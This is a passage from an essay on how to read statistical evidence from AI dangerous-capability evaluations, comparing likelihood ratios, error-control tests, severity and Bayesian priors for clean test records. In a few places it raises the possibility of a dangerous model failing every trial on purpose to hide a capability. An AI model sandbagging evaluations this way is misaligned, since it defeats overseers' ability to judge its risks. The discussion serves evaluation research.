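The law of likelihood also limits what a clean record can show about rare harms. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk on a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety from a set of prompts, the result that reaches the ceiling is a clean record. Kaur mostly compares a harm rate p with a rate half as high, since a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. Kaur's ratios have the elevated rate on top. Turned over, so that numbers above 1 favour the lower rate, the ratio for a clean record of n prompts is

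((1 − p/2)/(1 − p))^n.

When p is small, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio favouring a harm rate of p/2 over p after a clean record on n prompts is about np/2. If the harm is ten times rarer, the same strength of evidence therefore takes ten times as many prompts. A clean record on the 520 prompts of AdvBench favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by almost 14 to 1. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, and 0.005% over 0.01% by 1.03 to 1, which is practically no evidence.

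We can also fix the number of prompts and ask how rare a harm may be before a clean record becomes uninformative. For 100,000 prompts and a required ratio of 2, Kaur calculates a limit of about 1 in 72,000. If the elevated rate is lower than that, no passive test (one that runs through a fixed list of prompts) of feasible size can reach even this ratio. A ratio of 2 is weak evidence, equivalent to drawing a single white ball from Royall's urn. To reach 8 with the same number of prompts, the elevated rate has to be at least 1 in 24,000.

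Kaur doesn't claim that any weapons category falls below the line, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. The result also assumes independent trials, and the line moves if testers adapt their attacks in ways that better distinguish dangerous models from tolerable ones.

Kaur shows that one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean record only when the elevated harm rate is below the crossing rate, at which the two results are equally strong evidence. The crossing rate is about 1 in 750 for 520 prompts, and it falls as the number of prompts grows. At an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, just below the crossing rate, one harmful answer favours the elevated rate by 1.5 to 1, and a clean record favours the lower rate by 1.3 to 1.

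The small version of the running example, with 20 trials, lies almost exactly at a crossing, where no successes favour the tolerable rate as strongly as one success favours the dangerous rate, by 2.3 to 1 in each case.

Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean record on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as one harmful answer. But both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single one is surprisingly few. Kaur notes that one harmful answer starts to favour the lower rate at twice the crossing rate. A clean record therefore outweighs a harmful answer that points the other way only in a narrow range of harm rates, between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for a test of this size.

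The same thing happens in the 100-trial example, where one success favours the tolerable rate over the dangerous one by 12 to 1. The success proves that the model can do the dangerous task, but the ratio only compares hypotheses about how often it does so.

### The choice of rival

The number of prompts a developer needs depends on which hypothesis the dangerous one is compared with. By Kaur's calculation, a clean record has to cover 458 prompts to favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by 10 to 1, because each harmless answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.995/0.99.

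If the rival hypothesis is complete absence, meaning that the model never gives a harmful answer, each harmless answer multiplies the ratio by 1/0.99, and 230 prompts are enough. A developer who changes the claim from "half as often" to "never" therefore needs half as many prompts, because the evidence per prompt depends on the gap between the two rates, which grows from half a percentage point to a full one. The stronger claim is also easier to refute, since a single harmful answer disproves it.

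This freedom to choose is central to Mayo's case against the law in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019). A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and both may be poor. A developer can get a large ratio simply by comparing a low rate with a much higher one. The 100 clean trials favour a 1% rate over a 10% rate by about 14,000 to 1 and over a 5% rate by 62 to 1, but over a 3% rate by only 7.7 to 1, just short of Royall's lower benchmark, and over a 2% rate by 2.8 to 1.

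An analyst can even choose the rival hypothesis after seeing the result. Royall gave the example of someone who shuffles an ordinary pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. This favours a trick pack of 52 aces of diamonds over an ordinary pack by 52 to 1. Whatever card turns up, some trick pack gets the same support, so a person who picks the rival after looking will always find strong evidence of trickery. Royall's limit on misleading evidence applies to each trick pack separately. A draw from an ordinary pack favours any particular trick pack only 1 time in 52, but it always favours one of the 52.

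Royall accepted this. He argued that if we still believe the pack is normal, it is because our prior belief was strong enough to outweigh the evidence. Mayo objects that low priors don't solve the problem, because a hypothesis constructed to fit the data may be plausible even though the data haven't tested it.

In a comment on *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, the pharmacologist Michael Lew proposed comparing likelihoods only within one statistical model, to exclude rival hypotheses of the "it had to happen" kind. Another commenter asked what stops anyone from widening the model to include both hypotheses. Lew answered that the wider model would have to give definite probabilities for every value of its parameters.

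Evaluations have a version of the trick pack that Lew's rule doesn't exclude. A dangerous model that fails every trial on purpose has a success rate of zero on the test, and zero is an ordinary value in the binomial model. The 100 failures favour this hypothesis over a 1% rate by 2.7 to 1. They favour a model with no ability by the same ratio, so they don't distinguish between the two.

A developer usually wants to compare ranges, such as "at most 1%" with "at least 5%", but Royall applied the law to single values and, with few exceptions, refused to extend it to ranges. In an example Mayo discusses, a new treatment works for 9 of 17 patients, while the old one worked for about 20%. A significance test rejects the hypothesis that the new rate is 20% or less. Royall won't call the data strong evidence for "above 20%" over "20% or less", because "above 20%" includes 90%, and the data are 22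 times less probable if the rate is 90% than if it is 20%. Mayo finds this demand idiosyncratic, since someone who infers that the rate is above 20% hasn't claimed that it is as high as 90%.

A clean record avoids this dispute. Its probability falls as the rate rises, so it favours every rate of 1% or less over every rate of 5% or more by at least 62 to 1. This depends on the gap between the two ranges. If a developer compares "at most 1%" with "more than 1%", no strong ratio holds for every pair of rates, because the data barely distinguish 1% from 1.1%. For harder cases, *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) recommends e-values, which generalise likelihood ratios. Statisticians can often construct them for ranges, and they keep Royall's limit on misleading evidence.

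### Reporting the whole likelihood function

Likelihoodists can answer the charge that they choose convenient pairs of hypotheses well by reporting every comparison at once. Lew, replying to Mayo under *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, points out that likelihoodists fill their textbooks with graphs of whole likelihood functions rather than single ratios. After a clean record of n trials, the likelihood of each rate p from 0 to 1 is (1 − p)^n. The table gives the likelihood of some of these rates, with the ratio by which the result favours a 1% rate over each of the others.

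| Success rate | Probability of 0 in 100 | Ratio in favour of 1% | Probability of 0 in 20 | Ratio in favour of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.37 | 100% | 0.82 |
| 1% | 36.6% | 1 | 81.8% | 1 |
| 2% | 13.3% | 2.8 | 66.8% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 7.7 | 54.4% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 62 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 14,000 | 12.2% | 6.7 |

The best-supported rate is zero in both cases, as it is after any clean record, even a single trial. Hacking came to reject the law of likelihood partly because of such results. For example, if we capture one enemy tank with serial number 2176, the best-supported guess under the law is that the enemy has made exactly 2,176 tanks.

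How fast the likelihood function falls is more informative than where it peaks. After 100 clean trials, the result favours zero by less than 8 to 1 over any rate up to 2.1%; after 20, the same is true for any rate up to 9.9%. The 95% upper bounds, 2.95% and 13.9%, are the rates at which the likelihood has fallen to a twentieth of its peak. A likelihoodist and a user of confidence bounds would therefore get much the same information from the graph, although they would describe it differently.

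Mayo grants that the two sides are not so far apart once a likelihoodist reports enough comparisons, but she still asks what the ratios mean and whether 22, say, is large. Royall's urn example helps readers judge the size of a ratio, but Hacking doubted that equal ratios express equal support in problems as different as counting tanks and measuring widths. Neyman and Pearson would instead consider how often a ratio that large occurs under each hypothesis.

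The law of likelihood lets a developer report that, under the stated procedure, 0 successes in 100 independent trials favour a success rate of 1% over 5% by 62 to 1, and over 3% by 7.7 to 1. Without a prior, the developer can't conclude that the rate is probably 1% or less. The developer also can't conclude that the model lacks the capability, because the failures equally support the hypothesis that the model is hiding it. Whether the model is fit for release also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A developer with 0 successes in only 20 trials can report that this result favours 1% over 5% by 2.3 to 1, but should add that it favours 1% over 3% by only 1.5 to 1.

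## The error-control reading: how often a dangerous model would pass

The ratio of 62 to 1 comes from one observed result, 100 clean trials. Under the error-control reading, we instead evaluate the developer's rule for what counts as a pass, before seeing any result. We ask how often the rule would pass a dangerous model and how often it would fail a tolerable one.

*The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation* (Neyman, 1957) describes a test as a rule for rejecting a hypothesis if and only if the observations fall into a certain category. Statisticians now call this hypothesis the null hypothesis. Rejecting it when it is true is an error of the first kind, and failing to reject it when it is false is an error of the second kind. The experimenter caps the probability of the first error at a low level, often 5%. Of the tests within this cap, the experimenter picks the one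 with the most power, meaning the best chance of rejecting the null when a particular alternative is true.

The two errors in a release decision are passing a dangerous model and stopping a tolerable one. The choice of null hypothesis determines which error rate the test caps.

### Rules of behaviour

Neyman deliberately called such a test a rule of "inductive behaviour". *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (Neyman, 1957) describes what scientists do at the end of a study. They think of hypotheses that might explain the data, deduce what each would lead them to observe, and then decide what to do. Neyman considered this last step an "act of will", not a kind of reasoning, and he thought it useless to look for a formula for what scientists should believe.

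He also denied that beliefs alone determine what we do. When he flew on holiday, he bought accident insurance even though he was firmly convinced that the plane would not crash. A developer can likewise be convinced that its model is harmless and still refuse to release it without a test.

If a test is a guide to action, its error rates should depend on how serious the errors would be. Neyman criticised the statistician Ronald Fisher for automatically rejecting hypotheses at a fixed level of 1%. Neyman suggested a stricter level, perhaps 0.1%, where a false rejection would have grave consequences. In other cases, it may be worth relaxing the level to 5% if this makes the test much more likely to detect an important departure from the null.

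### Which hypothesis has to be rejected

Researchers usually take as their null hypothesis that there is no effect, for example that a drug does nothing. A developer who follows this convention takes as the null that the model is tolerable, with a success rate of 1% or less. The developer then flags the model only if it succeeds more often than a tolerable model plausibly would.

In 20 trials, a model with a 1% success rate succeeds at least once 18% of the time, so a test at the 5% level can't flag a model for a single success. The same model succeeds at least twice only 1.7% of the time, so the test flags models with two or more successes. But a model with the dangerous rate of 5% has a 36% chance of no successes and a 38% chance of exactly one, so it passes 74% of the time.

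The arithmetic is correct, but the test limits false alarms when it should limit how often dangerous models pass. It almost never flags a tolerable model, but it passes about three in four dangerous ones. Running more trials lowers that rate only slowly. With 100 trials, the test flags a model at four or more successes, and a dangerous model still passes 26% of the time.

Neyman's advice on choosing the null hypothesis avoids the problem. He defined the null so that wrongly rejecting it is the more important error to avoid. If releasing a dangerous model is worse than holding back a tolerable one, the null should be that the model is dangerous. The model then passes only if it fails so consistently that a model with a 5% success rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing as badly. If the developer allows no successes, this takes 59 trials, the same number that brings the upper bound below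 5%. Allowing one success raises the number to 93.

With this null, 20 trials can't produce a pass. Even 20 failures would be too likely, at 36%, for the developer to reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. Under the other null, the same 20 failures would count as a pass.

Studies that look for a significant effect of AI usually take the reassuring hypothesis, that AI has no effect, as their null. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes, for example, found no significant effect, which in a conventional test means that the researchers failed to reject the null. How reassuring that is depends on what size of effect the trial was likely to detect.

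The meaning of "power" also depends on the null. If the null is that the model is tolerable, power is the chance of catching a dangerous model. If the null is that the model is dangerous, power is the chance that a tolerable model passes. A reported power of 90% is therefore ambiguous without the null and the alternative.

*Tour I Power* (Mayo, 2018) discusses the statistician Stephen Senn's view of a similar switch in drug trials. A company could use the null hypothesis that a drug's benefit is no greater than the smallest one that matters to patients, so that a rejection would be evidence of a worthwhile benefit. Senn advises against this because a drug that fails its trial is often lost for good. His objection is weaker for AI models, since a developer whose model doesn't pass can test it further or release it with safeguards.

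Senn also points out that no test can have high power right at the boundary of its null hypothesis, and this point does carry over. A model with a success rate just under 5% will pass a test at the 5% significance level only about 5% of the time, the same as a model at exactly 5%. A developer therefore needs to specify a second, lower rate at which models should pass, which is why the running example has a tolerable rate as well as a dangerous one.

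### The price of demanding a clean record

A model with a 1% success rate completes 59 trials without a success 55% of the time. The rule that stops 95% of dangerous models therefore also stops 45% of models with the highest success rate the developer considers acceptable.

Models further below the line pass more often. A model with a success rate of 0.1% passes 94% of the time, and a model that can't do the task at all always passes. The clean-record rule is therefore a burden mainly for a developer whose model occasionally succeeds by luck.

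If a model must have zero successes to pass, running more trials makes false alarms more common. With 299 trials, the number needed to bring the upper bound below 1%, a model with a 1% success rate would pass only 5% of the time. A developer can reduce false alarms by allowing more successes as the number of trials grows. For each number of successes allowed, the table gives the smallest number of trials that keeps the missed-danger rate at or below 5%.

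| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a 5% rate passes | Chance that a model with a 1% rate is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4.8% | 45% |
| 1 | 93 | 5.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 5.0% | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 4.9% | 7% |
| 4 | 181 | 4.9% | 4% |

Larger samples make it easier to tell a dangerous model from a tolerable one. In 59 trials, a tolerable model averages 0.6 successes and a dangerous one averages 3, a gap small enough for chance variation to hide easily. In 181 trials, the averages are 1.8 and 9, which are far enough apart to set a cut-off between them.

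*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that counting successes in this way gives any model whose success rate is below the dangerous one the best possible chance of passing, among procedures that use at most n trials and keep the missed-danger rate below a given cap. The rule runs all n trials and allows a suitable number of successes. As n grows, such a model's chance of passing approaches certainty. The theorem also covers procedures that stop early, which can save trials on average but can't have higher power.

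To let a dangerous model pass exactly as often as the cap allows, the rule may have to decide borderline counts at random, for example by passing a model with four successes only some of the time. Few developers would want to explain a random decision to a regulator, and the rules in the table don't use randomization.

The smallest test that can keep both error rates below 5% has 181 trials. At that size, the choice of null hypothesis makes no difference, because a developer who took "tolerable" as the null would also set the alarm at five successes. The dispute over the null is therefore about smaller tests, which can keep either error rate below 5% but not both.

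No choice of null hypothesis settles whether a model with a success rate between 1% and 5% should pass. Under the 181-trial rule, a model with a 3% success rate passes 37% of the time. We can't call this an error rate, because the developer never decided whether such a model should pass. Senn calls it "ludicrous" to plan a drug trial as if the drug must either do nothing or have a worthwhile effect. It would be just as odd to assume that every model has a success rate below 1% or above 5%.

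A developer that follows Neyman's advice about grave errors may also want a missed-danger rate well below 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 90 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 135. A model with a 1% success rate would then pass 40% of the time with 90 trials and 26% of the time with 135. Lowering the danger line increases the number of trials much more. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that a missed-danger rate of 1% takes about 4,600 clean prompts.

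In the 100-trial version of the running example, a 5% test of the dangerous null allows at most one success. The missed-danger rate is then 3.7%, and the false-alarm rate for a model at the 1% line is 26%. If the developer allows no successes, the missed-danger rate falls to 0.6% and the false-alarm rate rises to 63%. A model with no successes passes under either rule, but the error rate depends on the rule, so a developer that would also have passed a model with one success can't claim the 0.6% missed-danger rate.

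### Underpowered negative findings

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative finding as a one-sided test of this kind. Given a safety threshold and the number of successes in independent trials, they work out when a developer can conclude that the true success rate is below the threshold. They derive exact tests, power curves, corrections for testing several capabilities at once, and a sequential version of the test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

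They then apply these tools to published evaluation data and find that several widely cited evaluations that reported negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

In a test whose null is that the model is dangerous, low power means that even a safe model would have had a poor chance of passing. So the finding gives no reason to think that the models in those evaluations were dangerous. The problem it identifies is that the tests were poorly matched to the claims. Twenty trials with no successes are enough to exclude a success rate of 15% at the usual significance level, but even that result cannot exclude 5%, so a 20-trial test has no power to support the stronger claim. A developer can often fix the mismatch by making a weaker claim.

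Neyman made the same complaint about experiments in the 1950s. In his lecture he imagined an experimenter trying a treatment 15 times to see whether it succeeds more than half the time. At a nominal 1% level, the test has only a 30% chance of detecting a treatment that succeeds 70% of the time, and a 9% chance if it succeeds 60%. Neyman called this a poor experiment. He thought that if experimenters realised how small their chances of detecting an effect were, they would abandon many of their studies and enlarge the rest.

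A developer could take the same advice. With a budget of 200 trials, it could run 20 on each of ten capabilities, but then it couldn't exclude a 5% success rate for any of them. If it instead ran 59 trials on each of three capabilities, it might exclude that rate for all three, but it would have no results for the other seven.

### When a failure to reject confirms anything

A developer might still have run a test that took "tolerable" as its null hypothesis and did not reject it. We can also use Neyman's work to judge what such a pass is worth.

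Fisher had objected that nobody can calculate how often errors of the second kind occur from the null hypothesis alone. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, agreed, and concluded that a testing problem makes sense only if the experimenter also specifies the alternatives. Likewise, a developer that has never said what success rate would be dangerous can't calculate how often its test would pass a dangerous model. Neyman added that power helps statisticians derive good tests, compare tests, and decide whether a failure to reject the null is any sort of "confirmation" of it.

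One of Fisher's textbook examples shows why the last use matters. Fisher had data on eye colour in 33 families of *Gammarus*, a small crustacean. He found no significant differences between families in the ratio of black eyes to red, and concluded that effectively all the families agreed. Neyman thought this much too automatic. In his view, Fisher should first have asked how likely such a result would have been if the families had differed to an important degree. If it was likely, Fisher should have reported that the experiment's size or design was insufficient to support a definite attitude either way.

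Besides pass and fail, evaluators could more often use a third verdict, that the test was too small. A small test that raised no alarms would then get this verdict instead of a pass, and the developer would have to run a better test before citing a result.

In his 1957 lecture, Neyman held that a decision in favour of the null is justifiable if and only if the probability of detecting an appreciable error was large, "say ·95 or greater". Two years earlier, he had argued against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that when a test has only a slim chance of detecting a departure from the null, failing to detect one is nothing like confirming the null. Mayo quotes the passage in *Neyman, Power, and Severity* (2014).

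By this standard, a pass from 20 trials with the tolerable null confirms very little, because the test had only a 26% chance of catching a model with the dangerous rate. With 100 trials and an alarm at four successes, the chance rises to 74%, which is still too low. The 181-trial rule only just meets the standard.

### From power to severity

Power is a crude way to judge a result, because it is the same for every result that leads to the same verdict. In the 100-trial test with an alarm at four successes, the power against a 5% success rate is 74% whether the model succeeded three times or never, even though a developer has better grounds for confidence if it never succeeded.

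The statistician George Barnard suggested in 1950 that researchers might use power to plan a trial and then switch to another measure once they had the data. Likelihoodists do roughly this, as the previous section described. Egon Pearson, Neyman's collaborator, replied by asking what the planning would mean if researchers then followed a different rule. In *Tour I Power*, Mayo likes the reply but doesn't think it fully answers Barnard. We still need to know how error rates calculated before the trial relate to the result we got.

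Mayo proposes calculating an error probability for the actual result. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) set two conditions for saying that a claim has passed a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test must have been very likely to produce a result that agreed with it less well. This second probability is the test's severity. It depends on the test, the result and the claim, so the same test and result can give high severity for one claim and very low severity for another.

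They illustrate this with a character called Ms Rosy. A test uses 100 measurements to check whether a quantity's mean is above 12. The standard error is 0.2, and the test rejects the null of "12 or less" if the sample mean is above 12.4. The sample mean is 12.3, so the test does not reject the null. Ms Rosy announces that the true mean exceeds 12 by at most 0.1, if at all.

The severity of her claim is the probability of a sample mean above the observed 12.3 if the true mean were 12.1. Since 12.3 is one standard error above 12.1, that probability is 0.16. With an excess of 0.1, Ms Rosy would have seen a result at least as reassuring as hers 84% of the time, so the test barely probed values just above 12.1. The same data support the much weaker claim that the mean is no more than 13, with a severity of 0.9997.

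We can calculate severity for claims about a model's success rate in the same way. The severity of the claim that the rate is below 5% is the probability that a model with a rate of exactly 5% would have succeeded more often than this one did. If this model failed all n attempts, the severity is the probability that the 5% model would have succeeded at least once, which is 1 − 0.95^n. The table gives severities for several claims and results.

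| Claim about the success rate | 0 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Below 2% | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Below 3% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Below 5% | 0.994 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Below 10% | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.88 |

After 100 clean trials, the claim that the model's rate is below the 5% danger line has passed a very severe test. The claim that it is below the 1% tolerable line has not, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce the same clean record 37% of the time. On this reading, the developer may report that the model is not dangerous, meaning that its rate is below 5%, but not that it is tolerable.

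After 20 clean trials, the claim that the success rate is "below 5%" has a severity of only 0.64. That is almost the same as the severity of "below 1%" after 100 clean trials, because in both cases a model at the boundary would average one success. A developer that uses 20 trials to show that a model is below the danger line has therefore tested that claim no better than 100 trials would test whether it is below the tolerable line.

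The 95% upper bound is the rate at which severity reaches 0.95. Severity can also be calculated for claims about every other rate, so a reader who needs to know about 1% or 5% can look up the severity for that rate.

When the model has no successes, the severity of "below p" is 1 minus the likelihood of p, so a likelihoodist and an error statistician are working from the same number. They can still disagree once the model has succeeded. One success in 100 trials favours a 1% rate over a 5% rate by 12 to 1, above Royall's benchmark for fairly strong evidence, but the severity of "below 1%" is only 0.26. The likelihood ratio compares only 1% with 5%, so it doesn't support the claim that the rate is no higher than 1%.

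Power and severity are equal when a model only just passes. In the 100-trial test with an alarm at four successes, three successes give the claim that the model's success rate is below 5% a severity of 0.74, which is also the test's power against a 5% rate. As Mayo and Spanos point out, power is therefore the lowest severity a passing result can have, and fewer successes give a higher one.

The philosopher Clark Glymour objects to severity in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, showing that it doesn't improve with sample size as power does. Power uses a fixed cut-off, and as the sample grows, the results that a given alternative would produce move further past it. Severity uses the observed result as its cut-off, so the cut-off moves with the data. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 5%, and the developer accepts "below 5%" whenever the severity reaches 0.95. The developer will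 wrongly accept the claim about 5% of the time, whether it runs 100 trials or a million. Glymour concludes that the required severity has to rise with the sample size.

This is correct, but as Glymour notes, the same problem affects Neyman–Pearson tests. A test with a fixed 5% level makes errors of the first kind 5% of the time at the boundary, however large the sample. Larger samples still help with models away from the boundary. In a large test, a model with a 10% success rate would almost never earn a high severity for "below 5%". The objection is a good reason for a developer that can run thousands of trials to require a severity above 0.95.

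Like the likelihood ratios, these severities apply only to the success rate under the stated procedure, not to the claim that the model lacks the capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that established methods can't give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

### One model, released once

In their most famous sentence, from 1933, Neyman and Pearson proposed to look for rules of behaviour that would ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", without hoping to know whether each separate hypothesis is true. Critics have objected to it ever since. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model wants to know about that model, and may take little comfort from knowing that the procedure would stop 95% of dangerous models in an imaginary series.

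In *Tour III Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (2018), Mayo describes several versions of this complaint. Hacking argued in 1965 that if probabilities describe only the long-run behaviour of a rule, the theory is not an account of inductive inference, but he later retracted this view. The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed that routine rules might be desirable in some settings, but denied that a rational person must always think about the long run or prefer routine to deliberation. Sober compared the theory to Pascal's argument for believing in God, since both recommend accepting a claim for prudential reasons rather than because of the evidence.

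The long run matters to some people who use evaluations. A regulator that sets one rule for the whole industry will apply it to many models over the years. If the rule requires an evaluation that misses 5% of dangerous models, then two out of 40 dangerous models will pass on average, and the regulator can ask whether the public would accept that. Levi's concession covers this case, but it doesn't help a developer with one model and one clean record.

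Part of Mayo's reply is historical. The 1933 paper opens with a debate between two French mathematicians, Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel, about whether probability can tell us if the stars of the Pleiades are close together by chance. Bertrand thought not, because there are endless ways to measure closeness and any group of stars will look remarkable on one of them. Borel thought such a test could work if the investigator chose a suitable measure before looking. Given this debate, Mayo reads the famous passage as a warning about hypotheses tailored to one set of data. The paper also describes using tests to seek information about what controls events, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Neyman and Pearson had given up on evidence.

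She also thinks critics exaggerate what Neyman meant by accepting a hypothesis. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach took it to mean acting as if one fully believed the hypothesis, even staking all one's worldly goods on it. For Neyman it meant taking one specified action instead of another, and that action could be as minor as ordering another test.

The more important part of the reply concerns the single case. Mayo and Spanos imagine a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam, a score that students who haven't mastered the material almost never reach. Her score is good evidence that she has mastered it, because otherwise she would very probably have done worse. This defends the conclusion better than noting that people who reason this way are rarely wrong, because it is about what she knows. We use the exam's error rate to interpret her result.

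The same reasoning applies to a model that fails all 100 trials. If its success rate were 5%, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. That is a reason to think this particular model's rate is lower, and the inference doesn't require an actual series of models.

Mayo extends the reasoning to AI research in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025). She argues that a particular claim should be judged by what the method is generally capable of finding, even when nobody can quantify that capability. If the method would easily have produced evidence for the claim even if it were false, the claim is unwarranted in this case too. An evaluation that a dangerous model would also have passed is therefore a poor test of this particular model, as well as a bad policy in the long run.

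I think the reply succeeds against the charge that error rates are irrelevant to the single case.

A narrower disagreement remains, because a severity of 0.994 does not mean that the model has a 99.4% probability of being below the danger line. Mayo and Spanos accept this because they want error probabilities to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

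## The Bayesian reading: what to believe after a pass

Bayesians assign a probability to the claim that a particular model is below the danger line. They treat probability as a person's degree of belief, called the prior before the test and the posterior after it. Under the updating rule Sprenger states, called conditionalization, a person's belief in a hypothesis after learning a result should equal the probability they previously gave the hypothesis conditional on that result.

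Suppose for now that the model's success rate is either 1% or 5%. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of each rate is its prior probability times the probability of the result at that rate, divided by the overall probability of the result. If we divide one posterior by the other, the overall probability cancels:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

After 0 successes in 100 trials, the likelihood ratio is 62, so a developer who began with even odds ends at 62 to 1 in favour of the tolerable rate, a probability of 98.4%. A colleague who began by thinking the dangerous rate ten times as likely as the tolerable one ends at 6.2 to 1, or 86%. After 0 successes in 20 trials, the developer reaches only 70% and the colleague 19%.

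### A rate that can take any value

A real success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so a Bayesian spreads the prior over the whole range. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The probability of s successes in n trials has the same form, so multiplying it by the prior gives a posterior that is also a beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + n − s). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) uses the same update to work out how far a limited number of test runs can justify approving an automatic landing system.

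The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally likely. After 100 clean trials, the posterior is Beta(1, 101), and the posterior probability that the rate is at least x is (1 − x)^101. That probability is 0.6% for x = 5% and 36% for x = 1%. After only 20 clean trials, the corresponding probabilities are 34% and 81%.

The uniform prior isn't neutral, since before the test it gives a 95% probability to the model being dangerous and only 1% to its being tolerable. Few people believe this about a difficult weapons task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that evaluators often can't defend a uniform prior, because they usually know something about how hard the task is and how similar models have done.

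### Predicting the next attempts

A developer also wants to know how likely a success is once people are using the model. A Bayesian finds the probability that the next m attempts all fail by averaging (1 − p)^m over the posterior for the success rate p. With a uniform prior and n clean trials, the answer is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 100 clean trials, the next 100 attempts will all fail with probability 101/201, so the chance of at least one success is about 50%.

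Now suppose the developer puts half the prior on complete inability, a success rate of exactly zero, and spreads the other half uniformly over all rates. A model with no ability always fails all 100 trials, while a model whose rate comes from the uniform half does so with probability 1/101. After 100 failures, the posterior probability of complete inability is therefore 101/102, or 99%. There is a 1% chance that the model has some ability, and if it does, it has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts. The overall chance of a success in those attempts is therefore about 0.5%.

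The two answers differ a hundredfold on the same data. Both priors imply that the rate is almost certainly below 5%, but the prediction depends on whether the rate is exactly zero or merely small, and the trials provide little evidence about which. Their clean record is only 1.65 times as likely if the rate is zero as if it is 0.5%, yet a model with a 0.5% rate has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts. The uniform prior gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so someone who holds it can never conclude from a clean record that the model is unable to do the task.

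The gap between the two priors' predictions widens as the model is used more. Jones and colleagues ask how to predict whether any of 10,000 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) will work after 100 from the same source have failed. The probability that at least one works is 99% under the uniform prior and 1% under the prior that puts half its weight on inability.

The second prior's confidence comes largely from its uniform half, under which a capable model would probably succeed often, so a clean record counts heavily against capability. If the developer spreads that half only over rates from 0 to 10%, the chance of a success in the next 100 attempts rises from 0.5% to 4.5%, although the prior on inability is still one half. Kaur goes further, arguing that when harmful outputs are rare, a clean result barely distinguishes a model that can produce one under some procedure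 from a model that never can. A developer who reports "a 50% prior that the model can't do it" has therefore not said how often the model would succeed if it could, which is also part of the prior.

A frequentist can also address prediction. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next session shows a kind of failure that testers haven't yet seen. They adapt the ecological problem of estimating the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. Their procedure guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, this risk is below a chosen threshold when testing stops. The procedure uses no prior, and on records of real coding sessions its bounds were tighter than those of the classic method. But the 95% is how often the procedure works over repeated use, not the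 probability that this particular model's risk is below the threshold. The basic guarantee also assumes that test sessions resemble the sessions after release.

### Why the posterior nearly equals the severity

With a uniform prior and 100 clean trials, the posterior probability that the rate is below 5% is 1 − 0.95^101, or 0.994. The severity of the same claim is 1 − 0.95^100, which is also 0.994. The formulas differ because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra clean trial. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found the same constant difference, which in their case was one mile of driving.

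The numbers still mean different things. Severity is the probability that a model with a 5% rate would have done worse than this one. The posterior is the probability that this model's rate is below 5%, which depends on the prior. The colleague who began with odds of ten to one in favor of the dangerous rate now gives "below 5%" a probability of 86%, while the severity of that claim is 0.994 whatever the prior.

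Another difference is that the posterior probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%, but their severities need not. After the clean record, the posterior probability is 64% for "below 1%" and 36% for "1% or more". The severity for "below 1%" is 0.63, so the record is a moderate test of that claim. The record is no test of "1% or more", which has a severity of zero because no result could have agreed less well with it than no successes at all.

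A gate designer can make the same mistake with the missed-danger rate. The landing-controller study instead uses the posterior false-approval risk, which is the probability that an approved system falls short of the standard. If a pass requires 100 clean trials, the missed-danger rate is 0.6%, but for the sceptical colleague, a model that passed has a 14% chance of being dangerous.

### Where a prior can come from

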